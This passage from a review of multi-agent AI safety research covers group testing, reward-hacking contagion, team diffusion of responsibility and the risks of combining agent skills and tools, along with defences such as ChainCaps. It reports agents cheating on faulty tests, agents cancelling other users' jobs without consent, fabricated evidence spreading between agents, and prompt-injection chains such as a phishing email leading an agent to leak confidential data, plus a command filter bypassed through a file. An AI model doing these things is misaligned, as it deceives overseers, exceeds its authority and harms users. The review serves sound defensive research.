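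Pierucci, Galisai and colleagues (2026) develop the proposal further in *Institutional AI*. They are most concerned about agents that each pass an audit and then drift into collusion. For example, two pricing agents might both learn that profits are higher when neither undercuts the other, without ever exchanging a message. As a remedy, the paper proposes a "governance graph", a formal description of who may act, what overseers can observe, which actions carry a penalty and how the system records evidence. It aims to make obeying the rules the most rewarding choice for an agent, whatever its goals.

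Fees and bonds only work on agents that respond to rewards. *Same Method, Different Task* (2026) describes a simulation in which Claude agents believed they were drawing on a shared stock that could run out. But the software granted every request in full, the stock could not collapse, and an agent's survival depended only on how much it took. The agents held back, and the most restrained went insolvent. They seem to have followed what their instructions described and ignored the actual payoffs. This is one experiment in an artificial setting, but it gives some reason to doubt that fees and bonds would influence language models as they influence traders.

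### What assessors ask of a deployer

The Gradient Institute, an Australian research organisation, has published two frameworks for companies that already use several agents. The first, *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2025), covers companies that control all the agents involved. Its premise is that "a collection of safe agents does not guarantee a safe collection of agents".

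It describes six ways for a group to fail. Errors can cascade from one agent to the next, and messages can lose or distort information. Agents that share a model can all fail on the same input. Agents can also agree when they should be checking each other's work, or make wrong assumptions about what the others know. Finally, goals that are reasonable for each agent can produce a bad result for the group, as when two departments' agents compete for the same budget.

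Reid and colleagues ask a deployer to test for these failures in four stages: simplified simulations, a realistic sandbox, a limited pilot with extra human supervision, and full deployment with monitoring. This resembles staged release, except that the deployer tests the whole group from the start. Reid and colleagues consider simulation the main tool before deployment, because an agent may behave differently after several rounds of interaction than in the first. The simulated agents should have the exact instructions and tools they will have in deployment, since even a small change in wording can alter the group's behavior. Testers should also repeat each run, compare the group with a single agent doing the same work, and deliberately add a malfunctioning agent to see how far its errors spread.

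Reid and colleagues suggest multiplying the failure rate observed in simulation by a safety factor, to allow for the difference between simulation and real use. If the simulated agents fail in 1% of runs and the company chooses a factor of five, it should plan for 5%. Choosing the factor takes judgement, and more complex settings need larger ones. But no factor helps with a failure that never occurred in the simulation, because any multiple of zero is zero. For rare failures, they therefore recommend adversarial tests rather than more runs under normal conditions. They also warn that close supervision in a pilot may hide coordination problems that appear only when the supervisors step back.

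The second framework covers agents that belong to different organisations. In Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026), *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, which the institute wrote for the Australian government, deployments fall into three tiers according to who governs the agents:

- **Singular governance:** one organisation controls every agent, as when the travel company's booking agent passes a request to its refund agent.
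- **Federated governance:** several organisations accept common rules, as they might in a marketplace where the travel company's agent negotiates with airlines' agents.
- **Open environments:** agents meet on the open internet and no central authority governs them.

A deployer should work out which tier its system belongs to, choose controls that suit that tier, decide whether to deploy at all, and keep governing the system afterwards. It should also recognise where its own control ends, which is easy to misjudge. For example, once a customer uses an agent to make a complaint, a company's customer-service system contains an agent that the company does not govern, though the company may still believe that its own agent deals only with people.

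Some of the recommended controls are simple, such as requiring an agent to fill in a form when it passes a request to another agent. In one example, a contractor asks a company's chatbot for a flight to a conference in Sydney, and the chatbot passes the request to a booking agent as ordinary text, without the departure airport or class of travel. The booking agent assumes the traveller is an executive from head office and buys a business-class ticket from the wrong city. With a form, the empty fields would have prompted the booking agent to ask for the missing details.

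Other failures are harder to prevent. Reid and colleagues describe an incident in AI Village, a public experiment in which agents from several companies share a chat and a file system. In mid-2025, OpenAI's o3 invented a contact list of 93 people. When it asked Claude Sonnet to look the list up, Sonnet created an empty file with a suitable name, and the other agents took the file as proof that the list existed. Four agents spent four days searching for it, although people repeatedly told them that it wasn't real. Using models from different companies did not prevent this. A comparison of over 350 models found that when two models both get a question wrong, they give the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, which also weakens DeepMind's hope that different safeguards will fail for different reasons.

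### How cheating spreads

The AI Village incident is a single case, but there are now controlled experiments on how agents influence each other. The largest study, *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026), reports 17 preregistered experiments with 20,111 agents. About 80% of the agents were the same OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Luna.

Each agent received a programming problem and a set of tests, one of which was wrong, so correct code always failed it. The instructions were not to tamper with the tests or write code for particular test inputs, and to report any task the agent could not complete. An honest agent therefore failed the test or reported it, while a cheating agent wrote code that recognised the faulty test and returned the answer needed to pass it.

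When agents worked alone, 7% cheated. Vaid then put agents in teams of 4 or 16 that could read a record of their teammates' earlier submissions, which the system marked as "accepted" if they passed the tests. Among agents who saw an accepted cheat in that record, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those who saw only honest work.

The effect depended heavily on the model. A single accepted cheat raised the rate from 44% to 96% for GPT-5.6 Luna, from 17% to 58% for GPT-5.6 Terra and from 9% to 86% for the older GPT-4.1. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases in which it saw an accepted cheat.

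Rejecting a cheat reduced copying but did not end it. When a note said that an audit had reversed the acceptance, 68% of agents still copied the cheat, down from 96%. In another experiment, an AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, but 34% of the agents that then saw them cheated too. Even a rejected cheat shows how to pass a test that honest code cannot pass. Warnings from an honest teammate in the team chat worked much better before the system had accepted the cheat. After a warning, 20% of agents copied a cheat that nobody had yet marked as accepted, compared with 82% for one that the system had accepted. Vaid therefore recommends running hidden tests before marking any work as accepted.

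Tests of a single agent in its usual setting would not have predicted this, since an agent that cheats 7% of the time alone can cheat 94% of the time with teammates. But a slightly better test of a single agent would have. In many of the experiments, Vaid showed an agent a record prepared in advance, so the "teammates" were only text in a file. Any developer could do the same before release. One of the apparent team effects also occurred without a team. In the first round, when the record was empty, 33% of team members cheated, and Vaid traced this to a sentence in their instructions saying that code which passes the visible tests is accepted. With that sentence, 30 of 68 lone agents cheated, while only 4 of 68 team members with an empty record cheated without it.

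Measuring how far cheating spreads, though, requires a group of agents. Vaid built 12 networks of 256 agents, each of which could see the latest code of six neighbours, and planted one cheater in every network. On one problem, the share of agents that cheated rose from 11% to 30% over three rounds. When honest agents posted warnings, it rose to only 12%. Agents with a cheating neighbour cheated 44% of the time, compared with 2% for the others. On a second problem, none of the 3,055 agents cheated. Whether cheating spreads therefore depends a great deal on the task, and two problems are too few to estimate how often it would spread.

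### Why a team may check less than one agent

Agents can also do worse in a team even when no agent sets a bad example. In *Aligning AI Teams*, Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) asked AI agents to write a program that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Treating a patient cost $4,000 and discharging one cost $500. The agents' goals were to catch at least 95% of sepsis cases and keep the average cost below $1,000 per patient.

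The agents could not meet both goals. Of the 100 patients used to test the program, 28 had sepsis, so the program had to treat at least 27. That alone brings the average cost to about $1,445. The experiment therefore measured which goal the agents would give up.

In some runs, a single agent did all the work. In others, a manager agent divided it among eight programmer agents that could not communicate with each other. The team's programs usually missed more sepsis cases than the single agent's. With Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, the share of cases caught was 59 percentage points lower for the team. The gap was about 35 points for Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7, but 5 for the older Opus 4.1 and 1 for Sonnet 4.6.

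A second task suggests that more capable models do not always make worse teams. When agents built a news recommender that had to balance page views against misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at 3 points, while the other four models had gaps of 12 to 17. So neither a model's solo score nor its gap on another task would have predicted how its team would do.

Srinivasan and colleagues attribute much of the sepsis gap to diffusion of responsibility, the tendency of group members to leave a problem to someone else. They had another model read the transcripts and note whether any agent had run the finished program on real data, noticed that it missed patients and tried to fix it. Teams did all three less often than single agents. Across the five models, the single agent's advantage was 24 points, but it fell to 4 after the researchers adjusted for these behaviours.

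That is fairly strong evidence, with two reservations. The model that read the transcripts had access to the outcome of each run, which could have influenced its findings, although it had to support each one with a quotation. On the news task, the same behaviours consistently explained the gap for only one of the five models.

Many obvious remedies were unreliable, including a group chat, having agents review each other's work, safety-focused reviews, and telling every programmer that it was personally responsible. Naming one programmer as safety lead, with authority to change any file, helped more. The most reliable remedy combined a safety lead with a document the manager wrote before dividing up the work, setting out the safety requirements. On the sepsis task, this brought the teams back to the level of a single agent. On the news task, it did so for every model except Opus 4.6, which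 remained 8 points behind.

The researchers also tried ten consulting assignments, some ethically dubious, such as helping a client get around sanctions. An independent ethics lead again helped with Opus 4.1, the model with the clearest gap.

Developers want agents to keep to their assigned tasks, but this failure comes partly from that behaviour. An agent that keeps to its task won't rewrite another agent's code, even if that code endangers patients. OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra partly because the model had trouble staying within its authorised tasks. A developer who corrects that problem too strongly may make agents less likely to intervene when they should. All the results come from Anthropic's models, and the researchers chose the tasks because earlier work had found that teams did worse on them.

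### Agents that serve different people

The agents in a team at least share a goal. Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen (2026), in *Worse Together*, studied agents that each work for a different user but draw on the same resource. They built 77 scenarios in four settings, and compared a single agent that served all the users with a group in which every user had their own agent. These are the results for Claude Opus 5 in three of the settings, where the agents in the group could send each other messages:

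| Shared resource | Measure of success | One agent for everyone | An agent for each user |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overnight computing budget | Share of the best possible value | 64% | 30% |
| Queue for a software release | Share of the best possible value | 92% | 81% |
| Full calendar at a clinic | Urgent patient booked in time and displaced patient rebooked | 84% | 71% |

In the fourth setting, agents placed group food orders or booked trips, and one user had a particular request. The single agent honoured that request about twice as often as the group of agents did.

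The causes varied. With the computing budget, many agents did nothing. As the group grew from four agents to sixteen, the share of Claude Sonnet 5 agents that ever acted fell from 66% to 10%. GPT and Qwen agents instead cancelled or shrank other users' jobs without consent, about four to seven times per run. Such runs usually scored higher, so a developer who looked only at the group's total would have counted them as successes.

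At the clinic, some patients gave the relevant facts over several calls. In 80% of the cases where Opus 5 missed one of these patients, some agent had all the facts by the end, but none of them had made the booking. Opus 5 agents that shared patient notes but could not message each other did better than those that could, at 81% against 70%. Clearer instructions, such as not to send an urgent patient elsewhere, raised the messaging group's success rate from 71% to 95%.

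Tests of a single agent would have been misleading here. Paliskara and colleagues chose requests that current models can handle, and the single agent handled a whole group's requests reasonably well. Many of the failures, such as a computing job that never finishes, are poor service rather than danger. But the clinic's patients needed urgent care, and nine of the 25 scenarios with group orders and bookings involved a request related to safety, such as an early meal for someone who takes medication on a schedule.

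Agents can also make a group worse off simply by being alike. *Warned alike, AI agents avoid the less-crowded road while people take it* (2026) reports an experiment where people and AI agents received the same warning before choosing a route. So many agents avoided one road that it would have been faster, yet they kept avoiding it. More than half of the 240 people had average travel times under an hour, but no agent did. In mixed groups with a large share of agents, people averaged 44 minutes and agents 80.

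Avoiding a road after a warning is sensible for one driver, so a reviewer who saw a single agent's answer would have found nothing wrong with it. But a developer who gave one agent the same warning 100 times would have seen how uniform its choices were, and could have calculated that a thousand copies would cause a traffic jam. When harm comes from many agents making the same choice, developers may be able to predict much of it by testing one agent repeatedly and adding up the effect of many copies.

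### How better coordination alone can tip a population

In these experiments, the researchers changed what agents saw or how they were organised. *Role Differentiation as Ignition of a Collective Information Engine* (Puelma Touzel, 2026) gives a mathematical account of how a small change of this kind could have a large effect even if every agent stays the same.

The model resembles two people meeting at a narrow doorway. Each can go or wait. If both go, they collide and each loses 1 point. If both wait, each gets 3. If only one goes, that person gets 6 and the one who waits gets 2, an average of 4. Agents that choose selfishly, with no signal about whose turn it is, average 2.5. They would gain an average of 1.5 points per agent per meeting if they could settle into roles where one goes and the other waits.

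They can do this if they see each other's reputations. Suppose that one agent happens to go slightly more often than the rest. Others notice and wait for it, so it goes even more often and its reputation grows. Whether this small difference grows or fades depends on the loop gain:

loop gain = persistence of reputations × agents' ability to read them × clarity of the signal × strength of the shared conventions

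If the loop gain is below one, differences between agents fade and no lasting roles form. If it is above one, the differences grow until the population has divided into agents that go and agents that wait. Suppose the gain is 0.6 and a platform's operator halves the noise in its reputation scores. In the model, this doubles the gain to 1.2. Roughly, a difference that used to shrink by 40% each time round the loop now grows by 20%, and after ten rounds it is about six times as large. The agents' own abilities haven't changed, so a test of any one of them would give the same result before and after.

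When there are several kinds of role, they can appear in the model one at a time or in a sudden avalanche. Puelma Touzel shows that, given enough data, the pattern of small differences below the threshold can be used to predict which will happen. An operator could then keep the gain below one, for example by making reputations less visible, but would give up the benefits of coordination.

The theory describes simple simulated agents, and nobody has yet measured the loop gain of a real population of language models. The collective behaviour it predicts is also not harmful in itself. Agents that take turns at a doorway, for example, are better off. The model is most useful as a warning that improving a platform can change a population's behaviour as much as improving the agents would, though developers rarely think a new reputation score needs a safety test.

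### From simulated groups to real networks

The experiments show that groups can behave very differently from their members, but they don't show how often this happens in practice. The researchers designed the tasks to create a conflict: a test that honest code cannot pass, two goals that exclude each other, or a budget too small for everyone. Figures such as 94% and 59 points therefore measure what happens once such a conflict exists. Agents may also treat a simulation as a story or recognise it as a test, and either could change the result.

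Groups of agents are also less common in practice than the theory suggests. The Gradient Institute consulted companies in mid-2026 and found that few had deliberately connected their agents. Customer-facing agents usually had narrow tasks, and often only one was active at a time. The main exceptions were coding agents that start their own helper agents, and agents that interact unintentionally because they work on the same documents, calendars or code. The experiments on shared code and calendars are therefore more relevant to current use than those on large networks.

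DeepMind's proposal is even further from current practice. Tomašev and colleagues say that their framework is for a future network and that many of its measures don't exist yet. Its strongest safeguard would insulate the marketplace from the internet and the financial system, and have people check outputs before they affect the outside world. This would be expensive. If a person spent 30 seconds on each of the travel company's 100,000 daily requests, the company would need about 100 full-time reviewers. If it checked only a sample, harmful actions could get through. Tomašev and colleagues acknowledge this conflict, which they call the leakage problem: agents are valuable because they can affect the real world, but every channel they use to do so can also let harm out.

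Supporters of better testing also reply that developers can test groups of agents before release. Every group experiment described here is such a test, and several found inexpensive remedies. The cost is considerable, but a large developer could afford it. One run through 74 of Paliskara and colleagues' scenarios, with a separate Opus 5 agent for each user, processes about 3.4 billion tokens, the word fragments that models read and write. Vaid's experiments with prepared records would cost far less because they need only one live agent at a time.

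Group tests work best when one organisation controls all the agents and can apply what it learns. In a network of strangers' agents, nobody can appoint a safety lead or rewrite the agents' instructions. The case for governing the interaction itself is strongest there, and a small example already shows how it could work. In Paliskara and colleagues' group orders, agents often paid before they had read a message containing another user's request. The researchers changed the ordering platform so that no agent, whoever had built it, could check out with unread messages. When they reran orders that had previously failed, Opus 5 agents honoured the request in 73% of them with the change and 46% without it.

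## How often harmless skills and tools combine into harm

A rule that stops agents from checking out with unread messages costs almost nothing, but most of the other measures are expensive. Whether they are worth the money depends partly on how often harmless parts combine into harm, and on where the harm comes from. If a risky pair of skills makes almost any agent dangerous, registries should keep such skills apart. If careful models rarely misuse the pair, and careless ones do harm without it, developers would do better to work on the model.

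### Counting risky pairs of skills

Wang and colleagues checked 1,520 ClawHub skills individually, then tried to count the risky pairs among the 651 that passed. Their scanner pooled the capabilities of the two skills in each pair, and 47,075 of the 211,575 pairs (22.25%) matched at least one forbidden pattern. For example, a skill that reads files, paired with one that sends data, matches the pattern for data theft.

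This figure mostly reflects how common two capabilities are. About 70% of all the skills appear to send data over a network, and nearly half appear to read files. When Wang and colleagues removed the scanner's test for outgoing network access, the share of flagged pairs fell by 92%.

The scanner also makes many mistakes because it searches documentation as well as code. It can count a sentence about calling an online service as network access, and "no API keys needed" as a sign that a skill handles credentials.

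Wang and colleagues checked a sample of 200 flags, 20 for each of the ten patterns. Two language models judged each flag, and then a person reviewed their verdicts and made the final decision. A flag was valid if both skills really had the capabilities and the harm was plausible. Only 39 of the 200 were valid. After weighting each pattern by how often it occurs, they estimate that 18.2% of all flags are valid, with a 95% confidence interval of 11.3% to 27.4%.

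The 18.2% is the estimated share of flags that are valid, not the share of pairs that are risky. One pair can match several patterns, so the 47,075 flagged pairs produced 78,878 flags, of which about 14,400 should be valid. To estimate the share of risky pairs, Wang and colleagues multiply 18.2% by the share of pairs that were flagged, 22.25%, which gives 4.05%, or about 8,600 pairs. This assumes that a pair's flags are either all valid or all invalid. If every valid flag belonged to a different pair, the share would be 6.8%. It could also be below 4%, because the patterns overlap and a few dangerous pairs may account for many of the valid flags.

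The raw figure is more than five times the audited one because the scanner flags pairs of skills that seem to have the ingredients for harm, while the auditor checked whether they really have them and whether anyone would plausibly combine them. The audit relied on one person, who saw the models' verdicts first and agreed with them in all 159 cases where the two models agreed with each other. A second auditor who had not seen those verdicts might have reached a different total.

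### Counting attacks that work

A stricter approach tests whether an attack on a combination succeeds. In *Detecting Insecure Compositions of Clean Agent Skills via Capability-Flow Graph Analysis*, Li, Fu and colleagues (2026) began with 13,598 skills that ClawHub had labelled clean. Their tool, KnotScryer, links two skills only if the agent can see the output of one and pass it to the other. It then looks for chains of links from private or untrusted data to a dangerous action.

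KnotScryer found 612 such chains. To test them, Li and colleagues planted hostile content where the first skill in the chain would read it, then gave the agent an ordinary task that used that skill. They tried each chain up to twice with each combination of three models and three harnesses. On average, 79.2% of the chains worked.

These chains look extremely rare. The 13,598 skills form about 92 million pairs, and KnotScryer found only 13 chains among the 1,062 most popular skills. If each chain is a pair, a random set of 20 popular skills has less than a 1% chance of containing one. But the 4% estimate implies that 20 random skills that passed Wang and colleagues' individual check would contain seven or eight risky pairs.

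But a comparison in the same paper suggests that KnotScryer's list is far from complete. Li and colleagues also tried a cruder method that matches skills by risk labels, much as Wang and colleagues' scanner does. It produced 829,462 possible links among the popular skills, and they attacked a random sample of 500. Between 8 and 204 of these attacks succeeded, depending on the harness. Even the lowest figure implies about 13,000 working links in total. KnotScryer seems good at finding attacks that work reliably, but we can't infer from its 13 chains how many exist.

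How harmless the parts were is also debatable. A second scanner, made by Cisco, rated every skill safe in only 84 of the 612 chains (13.7%) and flagged at least one skill in 522. A user who ran both scanners would have had some warning about most of the chains, though not about how the skills could work together.

Gandhi, Aviv and colleagues (2026), in *Scan Before You Install*, found far fewer dangerous combinations. They scanned 1,587 skills from 75 of the most popular code repositories on GitHub. Independent analysts confirmed 53 weaknesses in single skills but only two that arose from combinations. One of the two involves a skill that retrieves old conversations and a skill that posts messages to Slack. If the agent reads an attacker's instruction on a web page, the instruction stays in its history, and the agent may obey it when it later retrieves that conversation. In tests, GPT-5.2-Codex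 obeyed the instruction in 2 of 12 runs and GLM-5 in 7 of 12. Gandhi and colleagues don't know how many dangerous combinations their scanner missed, so two is a minimum.

Agents also get tools from Model Context Protocol (MCP) servers, programs that usually bundle several tools from one developer. In *Agent Smith in Action*, Zha, Li and colleagues (2026) scanned 10,121 of these servers, checked a random sample of 100 by hand, and confirmed 19 dangerous chains of tools on nine of the 100. In one example, a server has a tool that writes files and another that runs commands but refuses dangerous ones. The second tool checks only the command it receives, so an attacker can get around it by writing the forbidden command into a file and running the file.

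Zha and colleagues also ran the last tool in each of the 19 chains alone, and the harm never occurred. This is the clearest evidence that the harm can come from the combination. Nine servers in 100 is a reasonable estimate of how common such flaws are (95% confidence interval roughly 4% to 16%), though it is probably too low because the scanner's filters discard some real chains. With the filters off, Zha and colleagues confirmed eight more chains. However, people ran these chains by hand, so the results don't show how often an agent would run them.

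Zha and colleagues looked only at chains within one server, but the tools an attack combines are often on different servers. *Parasites in the Toolchain* (2025) examined 1,360 servers for an attack that needs three abilities: reading outside content, reaching private data and sending data out. It found at least one risky tool on 370 servers, but only two servers had all three abilities. So in most cases the dangerous combination exists only once a user connects several servers, and scanning servers one at a time can't find it.

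### Is it the combination or the model?

Wang and colleagues also tested whether models would act on risky combinations. They showed three Claude models the text of real skill pairs and directly asked them to download a program and run it. Claude Haiku 4.5 issued both commands in all nine trials. Claude Opus 4.7 issued only the download command in eight trials and refused in the other, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 refused every time. Six models from other companies fully agreed in anywhere from one to all nine of their trials.

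They then kept the request the same and changed only which skills those six models saw. Each model answered three times in each condition.

| Skills shown to the model | Replies that complied |
|---|---|
| None | 17 of 18 |
| One skill from the risky pair | 12 of 18 |
| The other skill from the pair | 11 of 18 |
| An unrelated pair | 12 of 18 |
| The risky pair | 11 of 18 |

Compliance was highest with no skills, and it was no higher with the risky pair (last row) than with an unrelated pair. If the risky pair had made the models more willing to do harm, compliance should have been highest in that row. Wang and colleagues conclude that in this experiment the models' behaviour depended on the request and the model, not on the pair.

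This weakens the structural argument in one respect. Spera's theorem concerns what a system can reach, and the control gives no evidence that agents often cause the harm they can reach, at least when a user openly asks for it. The control also suggests that a developer can prevent some of this harm by training the model to refuse, whatever skills the user later installs.

But the control can't rule out that combinations matter. The six models only wrote replies and had no tools, so adding a skill could not give them a new ability. The counts are also so small that one model changing its answer in all three runs would account for half the gap between 17 and 11. In most of the attacks that worry security researchers, the harmful request comes from a web page or email that the agent reads during its task, not from the user.

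Li and colleagues give an example in which the second skill did matter. Their agent had one skill that read email and another that sent it. A phishing message in the inbox asked for the company's audit correspondence, and the user told the agent to check the email and handle whatever was needed. The agent sent the attacker confidential contract amounts. When Li and colleagues removed the sending skill and repeated the test, the agent refused. This is only one case with one model, but it shows what the control left out. For the data to leak, the agent had to be able to send it and also had to obey the message.

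### Path risk and SCR-Bench

Xie, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Benign in Isolation, Harmful in Composition*, put these two elements into a formula. A path is a sequence of skills that an agent uses one after another, and its risk is:

path risk = chance that the agent takes the path × chance of harm once it does

For example, if an agent takes a path in 10% of tasks and half of those tasks end in harm, the path risk is 5%. Removing one of the skills reduces the 10% to zero. A more cautious model may reduce either rate, by not starting on the path or by stopping before the harmful step.

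Small risks can add up when there are many paths. If N paths each have risk r, the chance that at least one causes harm is 1 − (1 − r)^N. For 1,000 paths with a 0.1% risk each, that chance is 63%. Xie and colleagues call this an approximation because real failures are not independent. For example, a model that refuses one path may refuse many similar ones.

Their benchmark, SCR-Bench, tests three ways in which one skill can affect what an agent does with another. In capability flow, one skill finds a target, such as a file or device, and another acts on it. In trust transfer, one skill reviews a piece of software and reports that it looks safe, and the agent then installs it. In authorisation confusion, the agent treats advice from one skill as permission to approve a risky request. A trial counts as a successful attack only if the harmful change or approval happens in the simulated environment.

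| Mechanism | Average without the combination | Average with it | Range across models with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability flow | 0% with the first skill alone, 1.4% with the second | 33.6% | 0% to 91.5% |
| Trust transfer | 1.1% | 83.9% | 25.2% to 100% |
| Authorisation confusion | 15.7% | 34.0% | 7.3% to 88.4% |

The contrast for capability flow is partly a matter of definition, because an attack counts only if the agent uses one skill to find the target and the other to act on it, which is nearly impossible with only one skill. The differences between models are more informative. DeepSeek-V4 completed the harmful chain in 91.5% of trials and GPT-5.5 in 48.1%, but Claude Opus 4.6 did so in 1.3% and Opus 4.5 in none.

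When Xie and colleagues explicitly told the agent to use both skills, the average rose only slightly, from 33.6% to 35.9%. Most models that would carry out the chain had apparently found it without help, so the large differences between models probably come from how often they refuse.

Trust transfer gives better evidence that the combination matters, because an agent could have installed the harmful skill without any endorsement. Without an endorsement, four of the five models never installed it in 401 trials, and Gemini 3.1 Pro installed it in 5.5%. After an endorsement, four of the models installed it in 96.5% to 100% of trials, while Opus 4.6 did so in 25.2%. The 83.9% in the table is the average of all five. Xie and colleagues write in their introduction that most models exceed this figure, which is true but understates how close those four came to 100%.

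Opus 4.5 completed only 0.7% of the capability-flow attacks even when told to use both skills, but it installed the harmful skill every time after an endorsement. So a model's caution about one kind of combination may not predict its caution about another. A developer who tested only capability flow would have considered Opus 4.5 the safest of the nine models.

The evidence is weakest for authorisation confusion. In their summary, Xie and colleagues report that risky approvals rose by 71.8%, but this is a relative increase, from 15.7% to 27.0% of cases. That increase came from giving the agent a description of a related task, without a second skill. Strong advice from a second skill raised the rate further, to 34.0%.

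In a subset of 52 cases, Xie and colleagues also tested a second skill that reported plain findings without strong advice. Agents approved 18.4% of the risky requests with this skill, 35.1% with only the task description, and 14.6% with unrelated text. Much of this effect therefore seems to come from how a request is presented, and a developer could find it by testing a single agent with different prompts.

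The success rate of these attacks depends on the harness as well as the model. In Li and colleagues' tests, 65% of the chains succeeded against Claude Sonnet 4.6 in a harness called Hermes and 92% in one called OpenClaw. The pattern was reversed for GPT-5.5, at 83% in Hermes and 51% in OpenClaw. A registry therefore can't assume that a model that resists attacks in one harness will resist them in another.

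The evidence suggests that the combination of skills and tools determines which harms are possible, and that the model and harness largely determine how often they happen. None of these experiments included Claude Fable 5.2 or GPT-6.2 Astra, so rates for the strongest current models could be quite different.

### Permissions that narrow along a chain

Because models differ so much, some researchers prefer protection that works whatever the model is willing to do. Jiang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *ChainCaps*, describe a program that sits between an agent and its tools. It attaches a list of permitted destinations to every piece of data. When a tool combines several pieces, the result keeps only the destinations that all of them allow:

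permissions of the result = what the tool can pass on ∩ permissions of input 1 ∩ permissions of input 2 ∩ …

The symbol ∩ means "whatever the lists have in common". Suppose an agent summarises a salary spreadsheet together with public pay statistics:

| Data | Show to the user | Save in the HR folder | Email outside the company |
|---|---|---|---|
| Salary spreadsheet | Yes | Yes | No |
| Public pay statistics | Yes | Yes | Yes |
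| Summary of both | Yes | Yes | No |

If the agent tries to email the summary to someone outside the company, ChainCaps blocks the call. Rewriting the summary first, however many times, doesn't change this, because each step can remove permissions but never add them. Jiang and colleagues prove that when a call goes through, every source that contributed to it had that permission from the start, unless someone approved an exception with a signed, single-use token.

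This is more precise than a ban on combining file access with network access. The agent that files expenses could send receipts to the company's expense server, because the receipts would carry permission to go only there, but it could not forward them to a stranger, even if it received a hidden instruction to do so.

ChainCaps cannot trace a sentence to its source, however, because a language model may draw on anything it has read. It therefore treats all of the model's writing as possibly containing anything the model has read. Once the agent has opened the salary spreadsheet, ChainCaps may stop it from sending even a lunch invitation outside the company. On a set of difficult but harmless tasks, ChainCaps wrongly intervened in 45% of cases. Clearing the record at the start of each new task reduced this to 20%.

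Jiang and colleagues tested ChainCaps on 56 attacks and 26 ordinary tasks. Without it, the attack success rate ranged from 25.2% for Claude Sonnet 4.6 to 67.8% for the older Sonnet 4. ChainCaps lowered the rate to 4.8% or less for every model, and the agents still completed 96% to 100% of the ordinary tasks. Most of the remaining failures involved command-line work, such as writing a script to run later, where data moves without passing through ChainCaps.

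These results depend on accurate descriptions of the tools. For each one, somebody has to write down what data it supplies, where it can send data and which permissions its output may keep. Jiang and colleagues compared descriptions of different quality:

| Who wrote the descriptions | Attacks blocked | Ordinary tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| An expert | 100% | 100% |
| Someone with a checklist | 90.9% | 100% |
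| Someone without guidance | 27.3% | 50% |

Tool descriptions are written to help a model use a tool, and ChainCaps needs a separate list of permissions. Existing descriptions are a poor starting point for that list. *Description-Code Inconsistency in Real-world MCP Servers* (2026) compared descriptions with code for 17,030 tools and found that mismatches are prevalent. *Mitigating Taint-Style Vulnerabilities in MCP Servers via Security-Aware Tool Descriptions* (2026) found security guidance in only 7% of the descriptions in a sample of 1,856 tools. Someone who wrote the list from existing descriptions would copy their errors, and might not notice until an attack succeeded.

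### Checks at installation

Checking skills when the user installs them takes much less computation. Wang and colleagues built a checker that does this in two modes, both of which work poorly with a large collection of skills. The first mode warns the user when a new skill completes a forbidden pattern, but it gives no further warnings about that pattern once the collection matches it. More than half of the skills in the study match a pattern by themselves, so a user might see a few warnings early on and then none, no matter how many risky skills they install later.

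The second mode reports each flagged pair separately. At the average flag rate, a user with 20 skills that each passed the individual check would see about 42 flagged pairs, of which only seven or eight would be real risks by the 4% estimate. Many users would probably stop reading the warnings.

Gandhi and colleagues' scanner is more selective because it traces what one skill could pass to another. They tested it on 1,325 sets of skills, mostly from SCR-Bench, about half of which were risky. It caught 99.6% of the risky sets, and 98.7% of its warnings were correct. A language model that read the same skills without tracing these connections flagged 362 of the 657 harmless sets.

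The scanner's warnings would be less reliable in ordinary use, where fewer sets are risky. It wrongly flagged nine of the 657 harmless sets, or 1.4%. At that rate, about three in four warnings would be correct if 4% of sets were risky, but only about one in 15 if one set in 1,000 were risky. The lower rate of risky sets may be closer to what users would see, since Gandhi and colleagues found just two dangerous combinations in their search of popular skills.

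An installation check also can't predict what the agent will do later. It can detect that one skill reads salaries and another sends email, but not whether a given message will contain a salary. ChainCaps can take the data and the recipient into account, but it has to monitor every call and needs a good description of every tool. It also acts only during a task, so blocking a call may leave the work half finished.

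The two approaches can support each other. For the Slack combination, Gandhi and colleagues' scanner recommended a different Slack skill, whose tool for sending messages has its own approval setting. The user can let the agent run ordinary commands without approval but require it for each message. In this case, a check at installation let the user control the dangerous step later without tracking every piece of data.

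### Misuse spread over several models

None of these checks helps much when the parts are models from different companies. Jones, Dragan and Steinhardt (2024) raised this problem in *Adversaries Can Misuse Combinations of Safe Models*, before skills became common. They showed that people can get harmful results much more often from a combination of models than from any one of them, even when each model is safe by itself. Each model does only part of the work, and its part can look harmless. *Benchmarking Misuse Mitigation Against Covert Adversaries* (2025) later found that spreading out misuse in this way gave modest gains on cybersecurity questions and larger ones on biology.

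A model's refusals offer little protection here, because it may never receive a request it should refuse. Jones, Dragan and Steinhardt conclude that even a perfectly aligned model could contribute to misuse, and that red teams should test combinations of models. Testing these is harder than testing combinations of skills, because no single developer can see all the requests. Neither paper estimates how often people misuse models this way in practice.

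### Which figures estimate prevalence

The percentages in this research range from well under 1% to 100%, mainly because they measure different things. Some estimate how common a risk is among published skills or tools. Others come from stress tests, which measure how often something goes wrong in situations researchers designed to cause problems.

| Result | Type of figure | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
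| Wang and colleagues: 22.25% of pairs | Upper limit from a scanner | Pairs that seem to have the ingredients for harm |
| Wang and colleagues: about 4% of pairs | Prevalence estimate | Pairs with a plausible risk, according to one auditor |
| Zha and colleagues: 9 of 100 servers | Prevalence estimate, probably low | Servers whose own tools form a dangerous chain |
| Gandhi and colleagues: 2 combinations in 1,587 skills | Minimum count | Combinations that analysts confirmed |
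| Li and colleagues: 612 chains in 13,598 skills | Minimum count | Chains that one tool rated highly likely to work |
| Li and colleagues: 79.2% | Stress test | Success of attacks on those chains, with hostile content in place |
| Xie and colleagues: 33.6%, 83.9% and 34.0% | Stress test | Harm in simulated cases built around each mechanism |
| Jiang and colleagues: 25% to 68% | Stress test | Success of attacks without ChainCaps |

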